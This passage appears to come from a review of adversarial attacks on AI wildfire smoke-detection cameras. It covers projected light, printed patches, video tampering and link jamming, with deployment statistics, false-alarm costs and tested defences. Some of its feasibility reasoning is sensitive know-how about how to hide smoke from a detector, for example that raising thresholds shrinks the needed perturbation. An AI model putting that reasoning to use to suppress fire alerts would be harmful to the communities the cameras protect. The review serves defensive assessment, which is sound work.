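| 2 m | 16 × 16 | 36% | 33% |
| 3 m | 8 × 8 | 34% | 34% |
| 4 m | 4 × 4 | 15% | 10% |
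| 5 m | 2 × 2 | 10% | 0% |

An attacker who also had the classifier's weights did much better, with success rates of up to 100% indoors. Outdoors, with the projector about four metres from the camera, this attack succeeded 51% of the time at dusk and 42.9% at night, but never at noon. Man and colleagues attribute the failure at noon to strong sunlight and note that more powerful projectors exist. Smoke is also easiest to see on a visible-light camera in daylight.

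Distance is a greater obstacle for a mountaintop camera. By the paper's formula, the pattern's width in blocks is inversely proportional to distance, so the same projector would produce only one block of colour at 32 metres. (The formula allows finer patterns at three to five metres than the table shows, so those tests may understate the attack.) In a simulation on everyday photographs, a single block still made a classifier err half the time, but the simulation did not model getting the light into a distant lens.

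The ghost must also cover the target almost completely, and it moves when the camera turns. On a camera that takes 12 frames per turn, a fixed light might line up with the smoke in only one frame every two minutes, although that could be the only frame that shows the fire. Causing a false alarm would be easier because the ghost wouldn't have to cover anything, but a person checking the alert might see an odd patch of light.

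### Printed patches in the scene

Printed patches need no contact with the camera, but they are much less effective in the physical world than in digital tests. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested two patches on a fixed indoor scene of household objects. One was designed to suppress YOLOv3's detections wherever the patch appeared in the image, and the other had to overlap the object it was meant to hide from YOLOv5.

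The first patch suppressed far more detections at 30% of the image's width than at 12%. In a digital test on a tennis racket, it stopped working once it was about 400 pixels from the racket. It still worked when tilted by up to 40 degrees but failed when rotated more than about 20 degrees in the image plane. Certain colours of light made it useless, as did overexposure, which removed detail from the brightest areas. An attacker optimises a patch for an expected range of views, and a real camera's view can easily fall outside that range.

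Digital tests don't capture all of this, and in one experiment simulation made a patch look much more damaging than it was. Schack and colleagues measured an mAP of 0.40 for YOLOv3 with the real patch in view under one coloured light. When they imitated that light on a computer as closely as they could, the mAP was 0.14, about 64% lower.

Size alone nearly rules out a patch in a distant landscape. A camera that covers a full circle in 12 frames must see at least 30 degrees in each, which is about 536 metres across at a distance of one kilometre. Schack and colleagues' patch was weak when it filled 12% of the frame's width, which would be 64 metres at that distance. A patch closer to the camera could be smaller, but the attacker would need access to the site. A patch that has to overlap its target is even less practical, since it can't be attached to a plume. Ide and Yang likewise argue that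 abstract patches won't appear in surveillance images, which is one reason they tested clouds instead.

Newer patch studies still concentrate on solid objects at short range. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) considers a person who carries a patch past a surveillance camera, and *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) places patches under traffic lights. In the largest comparison, *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 8,000 evaluations of 23 physical attacks and 48 object detectors in a driving simulator. The simulator let them repeat each attack with the same weather, distance and viewing angle, which is almost impossible outdoors. But the targets were vehicles, people and traffic signs, so the results can't show how well any of these attacks would hide smoke.

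The benchmark's design would suit fire detectors, though. It measures an attack's success as

1 − (score under attack / score without attack)

and also tests each detector with random noise for comparison. A simulated plume in place of the cars would show how quickly a patch loses its effect with distance, although Schack and colleagues' results suggest that a simulator could exaggerate the threat.

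### Tampering with the video on its way to the model

An attacker who can alter the data between the camera and the model avoids the problems of distance, angle and sunlight. In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) built a device that sits on the connection and adds the same perturbation to every frame. They needed the weights of the detector, a YOLO model, to compute the perturbation.

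Wu and colleagues measured the effect on simulated driving videos. The perturbation made the detector draw an average of 346 boxes per frame on the map used to compute it, and between 25 and 100 on six other maps. It therefore worked in scenes it wasn't made for, as it would need to on a rotating camera. However, the study reports no success rate, and these tests measured only false boxes. Dozens of them on a mountain view would probably make an operator suspect a fault. Wu and colleagues say the same method can remove boxes, which would be more dangerous for a fire service. They also note that mAP can't distinguish the two attacks, because both can reduce it to zero.

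An attacker can also do damage without the model's weights by disrupting the camera's connection. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems* (Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz, 2022) describes interference with a home security camera's wireless link, during which the video slowed down, froze, lost resolution and then sped up to catch up. The researchers simulated these effects on two public video datasets and tested models that detect unusual events.

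A disruption of about 17 seconds lowered the three models' AUC from 0.85–0.89 to 0.68–0.77 on the first collection. AUC is the probability that an abnormal frame scores higher than a normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. On the second collection, the only model tested fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Most of the effects caused false alarms because the models scored the jerky motion as abnormal. Freezing the video instead hid abnormal events. In one test video, Mumcu and colleagues extended the freeze to cover an abnormal event, and the model's score did not reflect it.

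These models processed continuous video, in which 17 seconds is about 500 frames. A wildfire camera that takes a frame every ten seconds would lose only one or two in that time. To hide a growing plume, an attacker would have to freeze the feed for many minutes, and an operator's software could detect that successive frames were identical. Smoke detectors that compare frames would still be vulnerable during the freeze, since a frozen picture contains no change.

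### Fire alarms as targets

Security researchers have already attacked a type of fire detector that doesn't use a camera. Optical beam smoke detectors send a beam of light across a large hall and raise an alarm when smoke dims it. In *The System That Cried Wolf*, Shin, Noh and colleagues (2020) showed that they could remotely cause false alarms and suppress real ones on two commercial products from different manufacturers. They surveyed 16 products from eight suppliers and concluded that the same weaknesses could affect others. Even if a detector recognised the attack, the standards for fire alarm wiring would make it difficult or impossible to warn the control unit. In tests, one of their proposed countermeasures detected both attacks without stopping the device from detecting smoke. The experiments didn't involve neural networks, so they provide little evidence about the software in smoke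 cameras, but they show that researchers take deliberate attacks on fire alarms seriously.

### How plausible a deliberate attack is

Wildfire cameras usually stand on tall mountains or high-rise buildings, according to the Oregon Hazards Lab's *Wildfire Cameras*. Their height and isolation make it hard to aim light at the lens or fill much of the view with a patch. However, an intruder may still be able to reach a remote camera, and there may be nobody nearby to stop them.

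Some information useful to an attacker is public. The Oregon Hazards Lab's *Wildfire Camera Media Toolkit* describes ALERTWest, a website that streams more than 1,600 wildfire cameras live and provides panoramas taken every two minutes. An attacker could use these images to train a substitute model or compute a perturbation that works across many views, but the images don't reveal the detector's scores. Public feeds also let more people notice smoke the model missed.

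Access to the target model's weights matters more, since Li and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and the strongest version of GhostImage all relied on it. Without the weights, an attacker would need a perturbation that transfers from another model, and nobody has tested such transfer on fire detectors. Schack and colleagues describe their two patches as specific to the networks they were made for.

People have disabled real fire detection equipment with much simpler methods that required no knowledge of neural networks. CBS News' *Irvine police searching for man seen damaging, disabling wildfire detection equipment* describes a man who repeatedly tampered with a California site that had cameras and weather instruments. Clarke, in *Maybe he's confused about what these devices are!*, reported that he climbed a fence to reach it and that his motive was unknown. In Oregon, two men broke into a lookout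 tower in August 2022 and stole the batteries and solar panels that powered its fire camera, which put it out of operation during the fire season (Wildfire Today, 2022).

Subtler attacks may be a concern because they can be harder to notice than sabotage. If a camera loses power, its pictures stop and the operator knows that the area is unwatched. An altered picture can look normal while the model misses the fire, and an intruder at a central point in the network might alter the pictures from many cameras at once. But an intruder with that much access might also be able to delete alerts or switch off the model, which would be simpler than computing a perturbation. Hiding the smoke from one camera also achieves little if another camera or a passer-by can see it.

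For now, theft, vandalism and disrupted connections are more likely threats to a fire camera than an optimised perturbation. But the lack of reported network attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. Mumcu and colleagues note that a deliberate disruption looks almost the same as an ordinary connection problem, so an operator could record an attack as a routine fault.

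## What deployed camera networks show about errors and their cost

Fire camera networks miss fires and raise false alarms even when no one is attacking them. Their operators publish far more about successes than about errors. The available figures still give some idea of how much harm an attack could do, because a fire does the same damage whether a perturbation or fog hides it.

### The networks in 2026

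ALERTCalifornia had about 1,240 cameras in May 2026, according to Pineda and Peterson's *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (2026). CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion* reports that the network has since grown to more than 1,300 cameras, which have alerted the agency to 3,600 fires, more than half of them before any 911 call.

CAL FIRE gives no period for the 3,600 figure, so it is unclear what the figure covers. Jacobs, in *AI Camera Network Boosts Early California Wildfire Detection*, writes that the system flagged about that many fires in 12 months. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California* says the network "supported response efforts" for about 3,600 incidents in 2025, which could include fires that a caller reported and firefighters then watched on camera.

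ALERTWest, a platform shared by fire agencies, universities and utilities, has about 1,800 cameras across the western states. In 2025 it alerted officials to more than 900 fires in California before anyone reported them, by 911 call or otherwise, according to Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026). ALERTCalifornia's total may include some of the same fires, so adding the two totals could count those fires twice.

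Pano AI, a San Francisco company, has more than 1,400 cameras in 17 US states (Tracy, 2026, *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires*). Its software looks for smoke by day and heat at night. The company told Pineda and Peterson that it detected 725 US wildfires in 2025. One customer, the utility Arizona Public Service, said the alerts arrive an average of about 45 minutes before the first 911 call.

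Portugal's CICLOPE network monitors more than 2.7 million hectares with visible-light and infrared cameras on towers. Gonçalves, Brandão and Ferreira (2024) describe its original detector in *Wildfire Detection With Deep Learning*. The detector uses fixed rules rather than a neural network, and flags any region that suddenly becomes brighter or darker. It finds most fires within its range of about 20 kilometres but raises many false alarms.

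### Fires the cameras did not report

The most informative count comes from CAL FIRE's figures for 2024, which GovTech published. They include the total number of wildfires in the agency's area, so they also show how many the cameras did not pick up:

| Wildfires in CAL FIRE's area, 2024 | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras detected it before any 911 call | 636 | 8.4% |
| Cameras picked it up, but not before a 911 call | 1,032 | 13.7% |
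| Cameras did not pick it up | 5,885 | 77.9% |
| Total | 7,553 | 100% |

CAL FIRE's headline figure was that cameras had detected fires before a 911 call 38% of the time. This is 636 of the 1,668 fires that the cameras detected, or 8.4% of all fires. In 2023, CBS News reported that AI had detected 40% of fires since 10 July before a 911 call, without specifying whether this meant all fires or only those the cameras detected. The 50% figure that a CAL FIRE chief gave Tracy in August 2026 has the same ambiguity.

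Not all of the 5,885 fires are errors by the model, because a camera can see 60 miles on a clear day but can't see through a mountain or to the bottom of a canyon. Other fires may have gone out before they produced much smoke. The published figures show only that the system missed somewhere between 0% of the fires it could have detected, if none of the 5,885 was visible on camera, and 78%, if all of them were.

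### Natural false alarms and the people who check them

Clouds or fog triggered the detector in 3,231 of the 3,949 false-alarm images that Gonçalves and colleagues collected from CICLOPE. The other 718 showed fields and forest where shadows or changing light had triggered it. Most of the false alarms came between 8 and 10 a.m., when fog is common and the low sun casts long shadows. Real fires were most common between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m.

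Some false alarms depend on local features. Scientific American's *AI Could Spot Wildfires Faster Than Humans* reports that steam from the Geysers, a geothermal field in Sonoma County, triggered an early system from the South Korean company Alchera. A different company developed ALERTCalifornia's software and later had to train it to ignore the same steam. Expanding a network into new terrain is therefore likely to produce false alarms that earlier tests didn't reveal.

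People check the alerts in all four networks. Pano AI's analysts review each image before notifying the fire agency. In March 2026 they ruled out cloud and dust before reporting smoke in an Arizona forest, and firefighters contained the fire before it grew past seven acres. In California, staff at CAL FIRE's dispatch centres verify the alerts, and the state hoped AI would reduce their fatigue and the number of false positives (California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force, *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program*). Verification can be difficult in remote areas (US Government Accountability Office, *Science & Tech Spotlight*, 2025).

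CAL FIRE's 2023 trial provides a rare figure on how many alerts turn out to be real. In nearly two months, the software flagged 128 incidents before a 911 call, and CAL FIRE confirmed 77 of them (60%) as fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires* (2023). The other 51 amount to about one unconfirmed alert a day. *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026), a later account of the same period, mentions the 77 fires but not the 51 other alerts.

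Human review also helps train the software, according to the founder of ALERTCalifornia. But reviewers mostly see what the model flagged, so their corrections train it to ignore clouds. A plume it missed enters the training data only if someone later finds the fire and goes back to the images. Over time, this could make a detector better at avoiding false alarms than at finding faint smoke.

### CICLOPE's second filter

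To reduce CICLOPE's false alarms, Gonçalves and colleagues built a neural network that rechecks each alarm from the original detector. It combines DenseNet, a convolutional network trained on everyday photographs, with a smaller network trained only on CICLOPE images. They report 99.7% accuracy and a 0.20% false alarm rate.

The researchers had 8,991 images from 2018 to 2021, of which 5,042 showed real smoke, and kept 10% for testing. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply roughly these counts:

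| Test images | Filter accepted | Filter rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Real smoke | 502 | 2 |
| False alarm | 1 | 394 |

The 0.20% therefore represents one image. Gonçalves and colleagues divide the false alarms that the filter accepted by all the alarms it accepted, so the result depends on how many incoming alarms are real. In the test set, 56% were. The filter accepted 1 of the 395 false alarms, or 0.25%. If it accepted false alarms at the same rate in service, but only 1% of alarms were real, 10,000 alarms would include 100 fires and 9,900 false alarms. The filter would accept nearly all the fires and about 25 of the false alarms, so false alarms would make up about 20% of what it accepted, instead of 0.20%.

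The way the researchers assembled the images may also have made the test too easy. All the false alarms came from one region, Leiria, and the original detector had drawn their boxes. About 89% of the real smoke images came from a separate collection, where people had drawn the boxes by hand. The automatic boxes were much smaller, so the researchers added 150 pixels on every side, compared with 5 for the hand-drawn ones. If the boxes were roughly square, the average crop was about 344 pixels wide for the automatic boxes and 218 for the hand-drawn ones. The software resized every crop to 224 pixels, so the network could have learned to recognise the difference in scale instead of the smoke.

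Gonçalves and colleagues also tried raising the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 before 10 a.m., when false alarms are most common. This removed the one remaining false alarm and lost no fires, but one image is too little evidence for the change. The higher threshold would also make morning fires harder to detect. The filter cannot recover fires that the original detector missed, since it receives only alarms. The researchers planned large field tests next.

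### Seven million images a day

ALERTCalifornia's software processes more than 7 million images a day, according to Mori. This is less than the 11 million that 1,300 cameras would take if they all turned continuously, perhaps because operators often stop a camera to watch one place. At this volume, even a very low error rate produces many false alerts. If the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of the images, the result would be

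7,000,000 × 0.001 = 7,000 false alerts a day

or about five a minute. Suppose the cameras also found ten real fires a day, which is the average if all 3,600 fires fell within one year, and that each fire produced one alert. The share of alerts that were real would then depend on the false alarm rate as follows:

| False alarm rate per image | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
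| 2.4% | 168,000 | 0.006% |
| 0.1% | 7,000 | 0.14% |
| 0.001% | 70 | 12.5% |
| 0.0001% | 7 | 59% |

The top row uses the false alarm rate of one of Sandireddy's detectors at a threshold of 0.25. Only the bottom row, with one false alert per million images, comes close to the 60% that CAL FIRE confirmed in its trial. Merging repeated alerts about the same cloud would lower these numbers, but not plausibly by enough to make 2.4% acceptable. An operator therefore has a strong reason to raise the threshold.

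A higher threshold makes smoke easier to hide. Suppose the model gives a faint plume a confidence of 0.60, using the earlier formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the raw score. The plume's raw score is then 0.41. A threshold of 0.25 corresponds to a raw score of −1.10, so a perturbation has to lower the score by 1.50 to hide the plume. A threshold of 0.50 corresponds to a raw score of 0, so a drop of 0.41 is enough. In a linear model, the drop is proportional to the size of the perturbation, so at the higher threshold the attacker needs to change each pixel only about a quarter as much.

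The higher threshold also makes it easier for haze and noise to suppress an alarm. Ide and Yang's noise lowered the detector's confidence in the plume from 0.79 to 0.62, which would still have raised an alarm at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.7. The higher threshold makes false alarms harder to cause, whether by accident or on purpose. An operator who tunes a system mainly to reduce false alarms therefore makes it more resistant to attacks that trigger them, but more vulnerable to attacks that hide real fires.

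### What false alarms cost

The most direct effect of a false alarm is lost staff time. If a person needed 30 seconds to reject each alert, rejecting 7,000 a day would take 58 hours, or about seven people working eight-hour shifts. Patrick Roberts, a RAND researcher who has studied wildfire technology, told Pineda and Peterson that false alarms can take up a lot of time and attention.

False alarms can also take up crews' time. Axios reported that people review AI alerts before crews deploy, but the CAL FIRE chief who spoke to Tracy said the agency trusts the system enough to begin the process of sending resources when it receives a detection. If review and dispatch overlap, a false alarm may tie up an engine for a while, even if someone soon recognises that a cloud triggered it. None of the operators has published how often this happens.

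The loss of trust may matter more. Gonçalves and colleagues write that CICLOPE's false alarms hid the real ones and reduced operators' confidence in the system. If 7,000 false alerts a day were spread evenly across CAL FIRE's 21 dispatch centres, each centre would receive 333 a day, and a real fire about every two days. An operator who has just rejected several hundred clouds could easily reject a faint plume too. An attacker who could only cause false alarms might therefore still delay the response to a real fire by burying its alert among them.

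### What a missed fire costs

A missed fire keeps growing until another camera, a satellite or a caller reports it. If its edge advances at a steady speed in every direction, its area grows with the square of time, so a crew that arrives after 40 minutes instead of 20 faces a fire four times as large. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* likewise assumes in its suppression model that a longer delay typically means a larger fire that needs more resources. In the same model, even an immediate response could fail if it was too small, so early detection helps only if enough firefighters are available.

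Records from real fires show a much weaker effect. *Machine learning estimates on the impacts of detection times* (Huang and Wichmann, 2024) compared the delay between ignition and the first report with the cost of fighting each fire, using wildfires in Alberta, Canada, from 2015 to 2020. It used machine learning to control for weather, vegetation and terrain. Reporting a fire one hour earlier reduced the cost by 0.25%. That is about 370 Canadian dollars for fires of 4 to 40 hectares, which cost an average of about 148,000 dollars to fight.

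Huang and Wichmann also found no significant link between the reporting delay and a fire's final size. The smallest fires, under 0.1 hectares, went unreported for an average of 12.6 hours, compared with 10.5 hours for those of 4 to 40 hectares. They conclude that savings on firefighting alone don't justify investment in faster detection.

The cost estimate leaves out fires larger than 40 hectares, which were rare but accounted for most of the spending, so it is not good evidence that missed fires are harmless. In 2019, 21 fires of more than 200 hectares accounted for over 88% of Alberta's firefighting costs, and one fire accounted for half. If earlier detection prevented even one such fire in several years, the saving could far exceed the estimate. The estimate also excludes burned homes, evacuations and damage to health.

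The relationship between reporting delay and fire size is also hard to interpret, because slow fires are harder to notice. A fire that smoulders in damp forest spreads slowly and gives off little smoke, so people may not notice it for days. The longest delay among the smallest fires was 681 hours, or 28 days. A fast fire soon becomes visible for miles. Late reports would therefore tend to involve slow fires, which could hide the harm that the same delay does when a fire is spreading quickly. Huang and Wichmann adjusted for weather and vegetation in one of their tests of fire size, but daily weather figures can't fully account for how fast a particular fire was spreading.

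Operators' estimates are much more favourable. ALERTCalifornia's founder, Neal Driscoll, told Mori that the Trotter Fire of 2023, which crews contained at 52 acres, might have reached nearly 4,000 acres without AI detection. The article gives no method for this estimate, and Driscoll runs the network that it credits. The benefit for a typical fire is probably much closer to the Alberta result, and most of the total benefit probably comes from a few fires in dry, windy weather.

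Pano AI charges about $50,000 a year per camera, including analysis and round-the-clock staff. At that price, 1,400 cameras would cost $70 million a year, or about $97,000 for each of the 725 fires the company detected in 2025, although it probably had fewer cameras then. Savings on small fires would not cover this, so the case for the cameras depends on catching the rare fire that would otherwise become a disaster. A detector that misses a small share of fires could lose much of its value if that share includes the dangerous ones.

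### Who else would report the fire

A missed detection does less harm in populated areas because people there also report fires. Residents with phones reported the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 almost as soon as they began, according to GovTech. Cameras also add little when hurricane-force winds are driving a fire, as Pineda and Peterson note. An attacker who kept the software from detecting a fire near a town would probably gain only a few minutes.

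The cameras are most useful in remote places, where a missed fire is also likely to burn longest. A CAL FIRE battalion chief told Pineda and Peterson that in a few cases crews put out a fire and never received a 911 call about it. Fires at night can also go unreported. At 2:33 a.m. one July night, an AI camera flagged a fire near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento, that nobody had reported. Crews put it out before it spread beyond 30 feet square. If the model had missed it, the next report might not have come until morning.

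Satellites do not yet fill this gap. Geostationary satellites watch one region constantly but are too far away to see small fires (Callaway, 2026, *Inside the race to spot wildfires before they spiral out of control*). Satellites in low orbit can see them, but pass over a given place only three or four times a day. If the passes were evenly spaced, the next one would come three to four hours after a fire started, on average, and cloud could still hide the fire. FireSat, a planned fleet of about 50 satellites, is meant to find new fires anywhere within 20 minutes. Its first three operational satellites launched in July 2026, and the rest should follow within four years.

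Lookout towers have become a weaker backup too. California had more than 600 in the middle of the 20th century and now has 217. People regularly staff about 50 of them, mostly during the day. Phones, aircraft and the cameras themselves have made the towers less necessary, but each closure makes fire detection more dependent on the software. The director of the Oregon Hazards Lab told Axios that a vast area of wildland still has no camera coverage.

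### What the records cannot show

None of these operators' figures distinguishes attacks from ordinary errors. If a perturbation hid a plume, the fire would appear among the thousands that the cameras did not detect, along with fires hidden behind ridges. A deliberate false alarm would look the same in the figures as one caused by a cloud. To tell the difference, operators would have to compare the frame that reached the model with an untouched copy from the camera, and nothing in the published records suggests that they routinely do this.

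The records also contain no miss rate, although CAL FIRE could estimate one from data it probably already has. Staff could randomly sample 300 of the 5,885 fires from 2024 and check any archived frames from the nearest cameras, starting at the estimated time of ignition. They could then estimate the share with visible smoke to within about 6 percentage points, and so how many of the missed fires the software could have caught. Sorting those missed fires by haze, distance and time of day would show where the software is weakest. ALERTWest and Pano AI could do the same, but their published totals include only the fires they found. As of May 2025, the GAO described the effectiveness of wildfire detection technologies as still under assessment.

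## Which protections have been tested

Researchers have proposed more protections for fire detectors than they have tested under attack. Adversarial training is the one with direct evidence; Kose and Zhou tried it on their drone classifier in *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition*. Researchers have tested most of the others only on ordinary fire images or against attacks on detectors of cars, people and everyday objects.

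### WARP's four training changes

Ide and Yang propose four ways to vary a smoke detector's training images: adding WARP's noise at levels of *a* from 0.1 to 0.4, pasting clouds into the sky and around the horizon, combining smoke and smoke-free pictures into collages, and cutting frames into quarters and enlarging each quarter.

Ide and Yang write in their abstract that WARP's augmentations improve precision and robustness, but in their conclusion they leave the detailed analysis to future studies. Four searches found no later study that tested the augmentations. Kose and Zhou cite them as having improved accuracy, although Ide and Yang never measured this effect.

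The quarter-image crops look the most promising for small plumes. A plume that covers 0.175% of a frame covers 0.7% of a quarter, and its box grows from about 27 to 54 pixels wide at the detector's input. But the horizontal cut runs through the middle of the frame, where most smoke in the Californian test images lies, so it would cut many plumes in two. Overlapping crops would avoid this. Collages shrink plumes, as Ide and Yang acknowledge. The software they used makes collages by default, so their models had probably already trained on some.

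Training on WARP's noise would probably raise a model's score on WARP's noise test, but that wouldn't show resistance to gradient attacks. Ordinary augmentation, such as flipping and rotating images, hasn't been shown to protect against them either. The paper that ran FGSM on its own fire classifier reports no attack on the version trained with augmentation, only its accuracy on unaltered images.

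### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. In the notation used earlier, with θ for the model's weights, it solves

min over θ of E[ max over |r| ≤ ε of Loss(θ, x + r, l) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem from the first section. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss, averaged (E) over the training images. In practice, PGD finds an approximate r for each image, so training with a weak attack gives weak protection.

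The method slows training because each PGD step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. With ten steps, an attacked image takes about 11 times as much computing as an unaltered one. Kose and Zhou attacked half their training images, so training would take about six times as long with ten steps and 16 times as long with 30. The attack runs only during training, so the number of steps doesn't affect the finished model's speed on the drone, although Kose and Zhou suggest that it does.

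| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 93.25% | 91% |
| Accuracy under PGD, all settings | 21–31.25% | 75–87.2% |
| Fires given another label (of 100, unaltered) | 2 | 8 |
| Other images labelled fire (of 300, unaltered) | 18 or 19 | 10 |

Overall accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about two points, but the number of unrecognised fires rose from two to eight. With only 100 fires, that increase could be due to chance. If it isn't, a fire service that used this protection against a rare attacker would miss more ordinary fires. Kose and Zhou don't give the number of fires missed under attack.

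The results under attack also need to be replicated independently. Accuracy on 400 images must be a multiple of 0.25%, but five of the 45 published figures, such as 85.1%, are not, even allowing for rounding. At the weakest attack setting, all three budgets allow the same attack, so a single model should score the same under each, but the scores after adversarial training were 87.2%, 86.5% and 85.1%. Kose and Zhou trained separate models for different settings, which could explain the differences, but chance variation between training runs should then have put some scores out of order. Instead, all 45 fall steadily as the attack gets stronger.

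### What it costs and where it fails

Other studies report larger losses on clean images. *FrameShield* (2025), which covers the detection of unusual events in video, cites a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on everyday photographs fell from 75.8% to 65.8%. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), plain adversarial training lowered two models' scores on clean images by 9.5 and 6.9 points after three passes through the data, and never produced a robust version within five points of the original. A modified method kept the loss below five points, and the models it produced answered 47.3% and 55.3% of queries correctly under attack. The loss therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

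Object detectors are still much less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. RobustDet, which switches between sets of weights depending on whether an image looks attacked, outperformed earlier adversarial training methods. It still lost at least 20 points of mAP under attack, according to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

Protection also weakens when the attack differs from the one used in training. *AdROD* (2026) tested two adversarially trained detectors on attacked stop signs. The one trained on attacked images of people did noticeably worse than the one trained on stop signs. In *IPG* (2025), training on many different adversarial patches cut the success rate of newly made patches by about 35%, though accuracy on clean images fell. A fire detector trained only to resist PGD might therefore be vulnerable to a sticker on the lens.

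Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, reduce this dependence on one attack by limiting how sensitive the network is to any change. They build most of a detector from layers that keep

‖g(x + r) − g(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖r‖

where g is the network's output and L is a fixed limit. A small perturbation then can't cause a disproportionate change in the output. They combined this design with adversarial training and tested it on attacks that it hadn't trained on. It scored up to 15 points higher in mAP, at an IoU of 0.50, than a standard detector trained the same way. They left the part that positions the boxes unconstrained, so the result is an improvement in tests, not a proof.

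The design would be hard to use for smoke detection because it can't start from weights learned on a larger dataset, the way both of WARP's detectors did, and 2,704 smoke images are few for training from scratch. Lébé and colleagues also excluded transformers and found parts of YOLO models harder to constrain.

*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method for infrared detectors. It uses the fact that some types of object reliably look warmer than others, even when the weather changes their absolute brightness, and gives more weight to the most stable of these relations. With one detector and dataset, it improved average robustness by 9.0% over the next best method. A similar rule might suit fires, which are hotter than their surroundings, but the published tests cover other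 objects.

### The limit set by faint smoke

Faint smoke limits what any of these methods can achieve, because a perturbation within the usual budgets can remove the smoke. The plume in the earlier noise example was 0.05 brighter than the hillside, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. By darkening the plume, an attacker could remove 63% of that contrast with a budget of 8/255 and all of it with 16/255, at which point no detector or person could find the plume in that frame.

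Adversarial training at the larger budget could teach the detector to raise false alarms, because the perturbation could erase a faint plume and leave a picture of bare hillside labelled "smoke". A car or a person usually differs from the background by far more than 16 levels, so a budget that works for them may be too large for an early plume. The budget should therefore be well below the contrast of the faintest plume the detector is expected to find.

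Smoke detectors also have little training data. *ARMOR* (2026) presents a training method to protect aerial detectors with the same shortage, but those detectors look for cars, which, unlike smoke, have firm edges and a fairly constant shape.

### Looking at more than one frame

A camera photographs the same hillside again and again, so a detector that misses a plume once gets another chance. Suppose it misses on 30% of passes and the misses are independent. The probability that five passes all miss is

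0.3⁵ = 0.0024, or 0.24%

If the cause persists, as with a dirty lens or a fixed perturbation, the same plumes stay hidden on every pass and the figure remains near 30%. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between:

| Share of misses with a lasting cause | All five passes miss | All ten passes miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | 0.0006% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| All | 30% | 30% |

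Even if only a tenth of the misses have a lasting cause, the risk of missing a fire on all five passes is 13 times what it would be if misses were independent, and further passes barely reduce it. The calculation leaves out the growth of the plume, which should make the smoke easier to detect on later passes.

Many systems instead use repeated frames to suppress false alarms, by requiring several detections in a row. This delays real alerts. With a 70% chance of detection on each pass, the first detection comes after 1.4 passes on average, but three in a row take 6.4. At two minutes per pass, requiring three adds about ten minutes. The rule also does little against a bank of fog that triggers the detector on every pass.

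Other systems give the network several frames at once so that it can learn how smoke moves, but this doesn't always help. Hamdan and colleagues found that a version of their network that processed sequences was 93.3% accurate on their own data, compared with 95.2% for the single-frame version. They suggest that the scenes varied too much for the network to learn consistent motion.

Optical flow calculates the motion explicitly. It assumes that each point keeps its brightness as it moves, which gives

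u × Iₓ + v × I_y + I_t = 0

Here u and v are the horizontal and vertical movement in pixels, Iₓ and I_y are the brightness gradients in those directions, and I_t is the change in brightness between frames. If brightness rises by 4 levels per pixel to the right and drops by 8 levels between frames at a point, the scene has moved 2 pixels to the right. An error of one level in the measured drop shifts that estimate by a quarter of a pixel. At the edge of a faint plume, where the gradient may be only half a level per pixel, the same error shifts it by 2 pixels.

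Mahala and colleagues reduce such errors by smoothing the motion map while preserving sharp boundaries. The constant-brightness assumption still fits smoke poorly because smoke thins as it spreads, and a plume can change completely between frames taken two minutes apart. An attacker who can alter both frames can change I_t directly, so motion isn't inherently harder to fake than appearance.

Hamdan and colleagues' two-stage system, which looks for motion before classifying, kept false alarms low in fog. But it detects a plume only if both stages do, so if each stage independently catches 90% of plumes, the system catches 81%.

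Comparing frames over time can also help locate an attack. The version of *AdROD* that tracks changes between frames located adversarial patches more precisely than the version that relies on the model's uncertainty. The tests used driving scenes with digitally added patches, so they provide little evidence about cameras that take one frame every ten seconds.

### Other cameras, infrared and a second model

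Any backup is less useful if it can fail for the same reason as the main detector. If two cameras each miss 30% of plumes and their errors are independent, only 9% of plumes will be missed by both. A dirty lens affects only one camera, but fog or a network intruder can affect both, and a weakness in the model affects every camera that uses it.

The benefit depends on how the operator combines the cameras. If either camera can raise an alert, the system misses 9% of plumes. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but raises the miss rate to 51%.

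Infrared cameras fail for partly different reasons than visible-light ones, but a ridge blocks both, and a failed network link can cut off both. Zhao and colleagues describe earlier work in which heated bulbs, special clothing and simple patches fooled infrared detectors of people or vehicles. Fooling both sensors at once should still be harder than fooling one. Hamdan and colleagues report 90.1% accuracy on near-infrared images, but they tested these separately from visible-light images, so their results can't show how often both would miss the same fire.

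Adding a second model gives limited protection, because perturbations that fool one detector often fool others. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) created attacked images using a large YOLOv8 model and tested them on other detectors without using any knowledge of those detectors. The mAP of a smaller YOLOv8 fell from 33.26 to 2.93, while that of a detector based on a Swin Transformer fell from 32.47 to 8.57. A second model with a different design is therefore preferable, though the test used everyday photographs and transfer between smoke detectors remains unmeasured. The second model also needs to examine every frame, whereas CICLOPE's filter examines only the first model's alarms.

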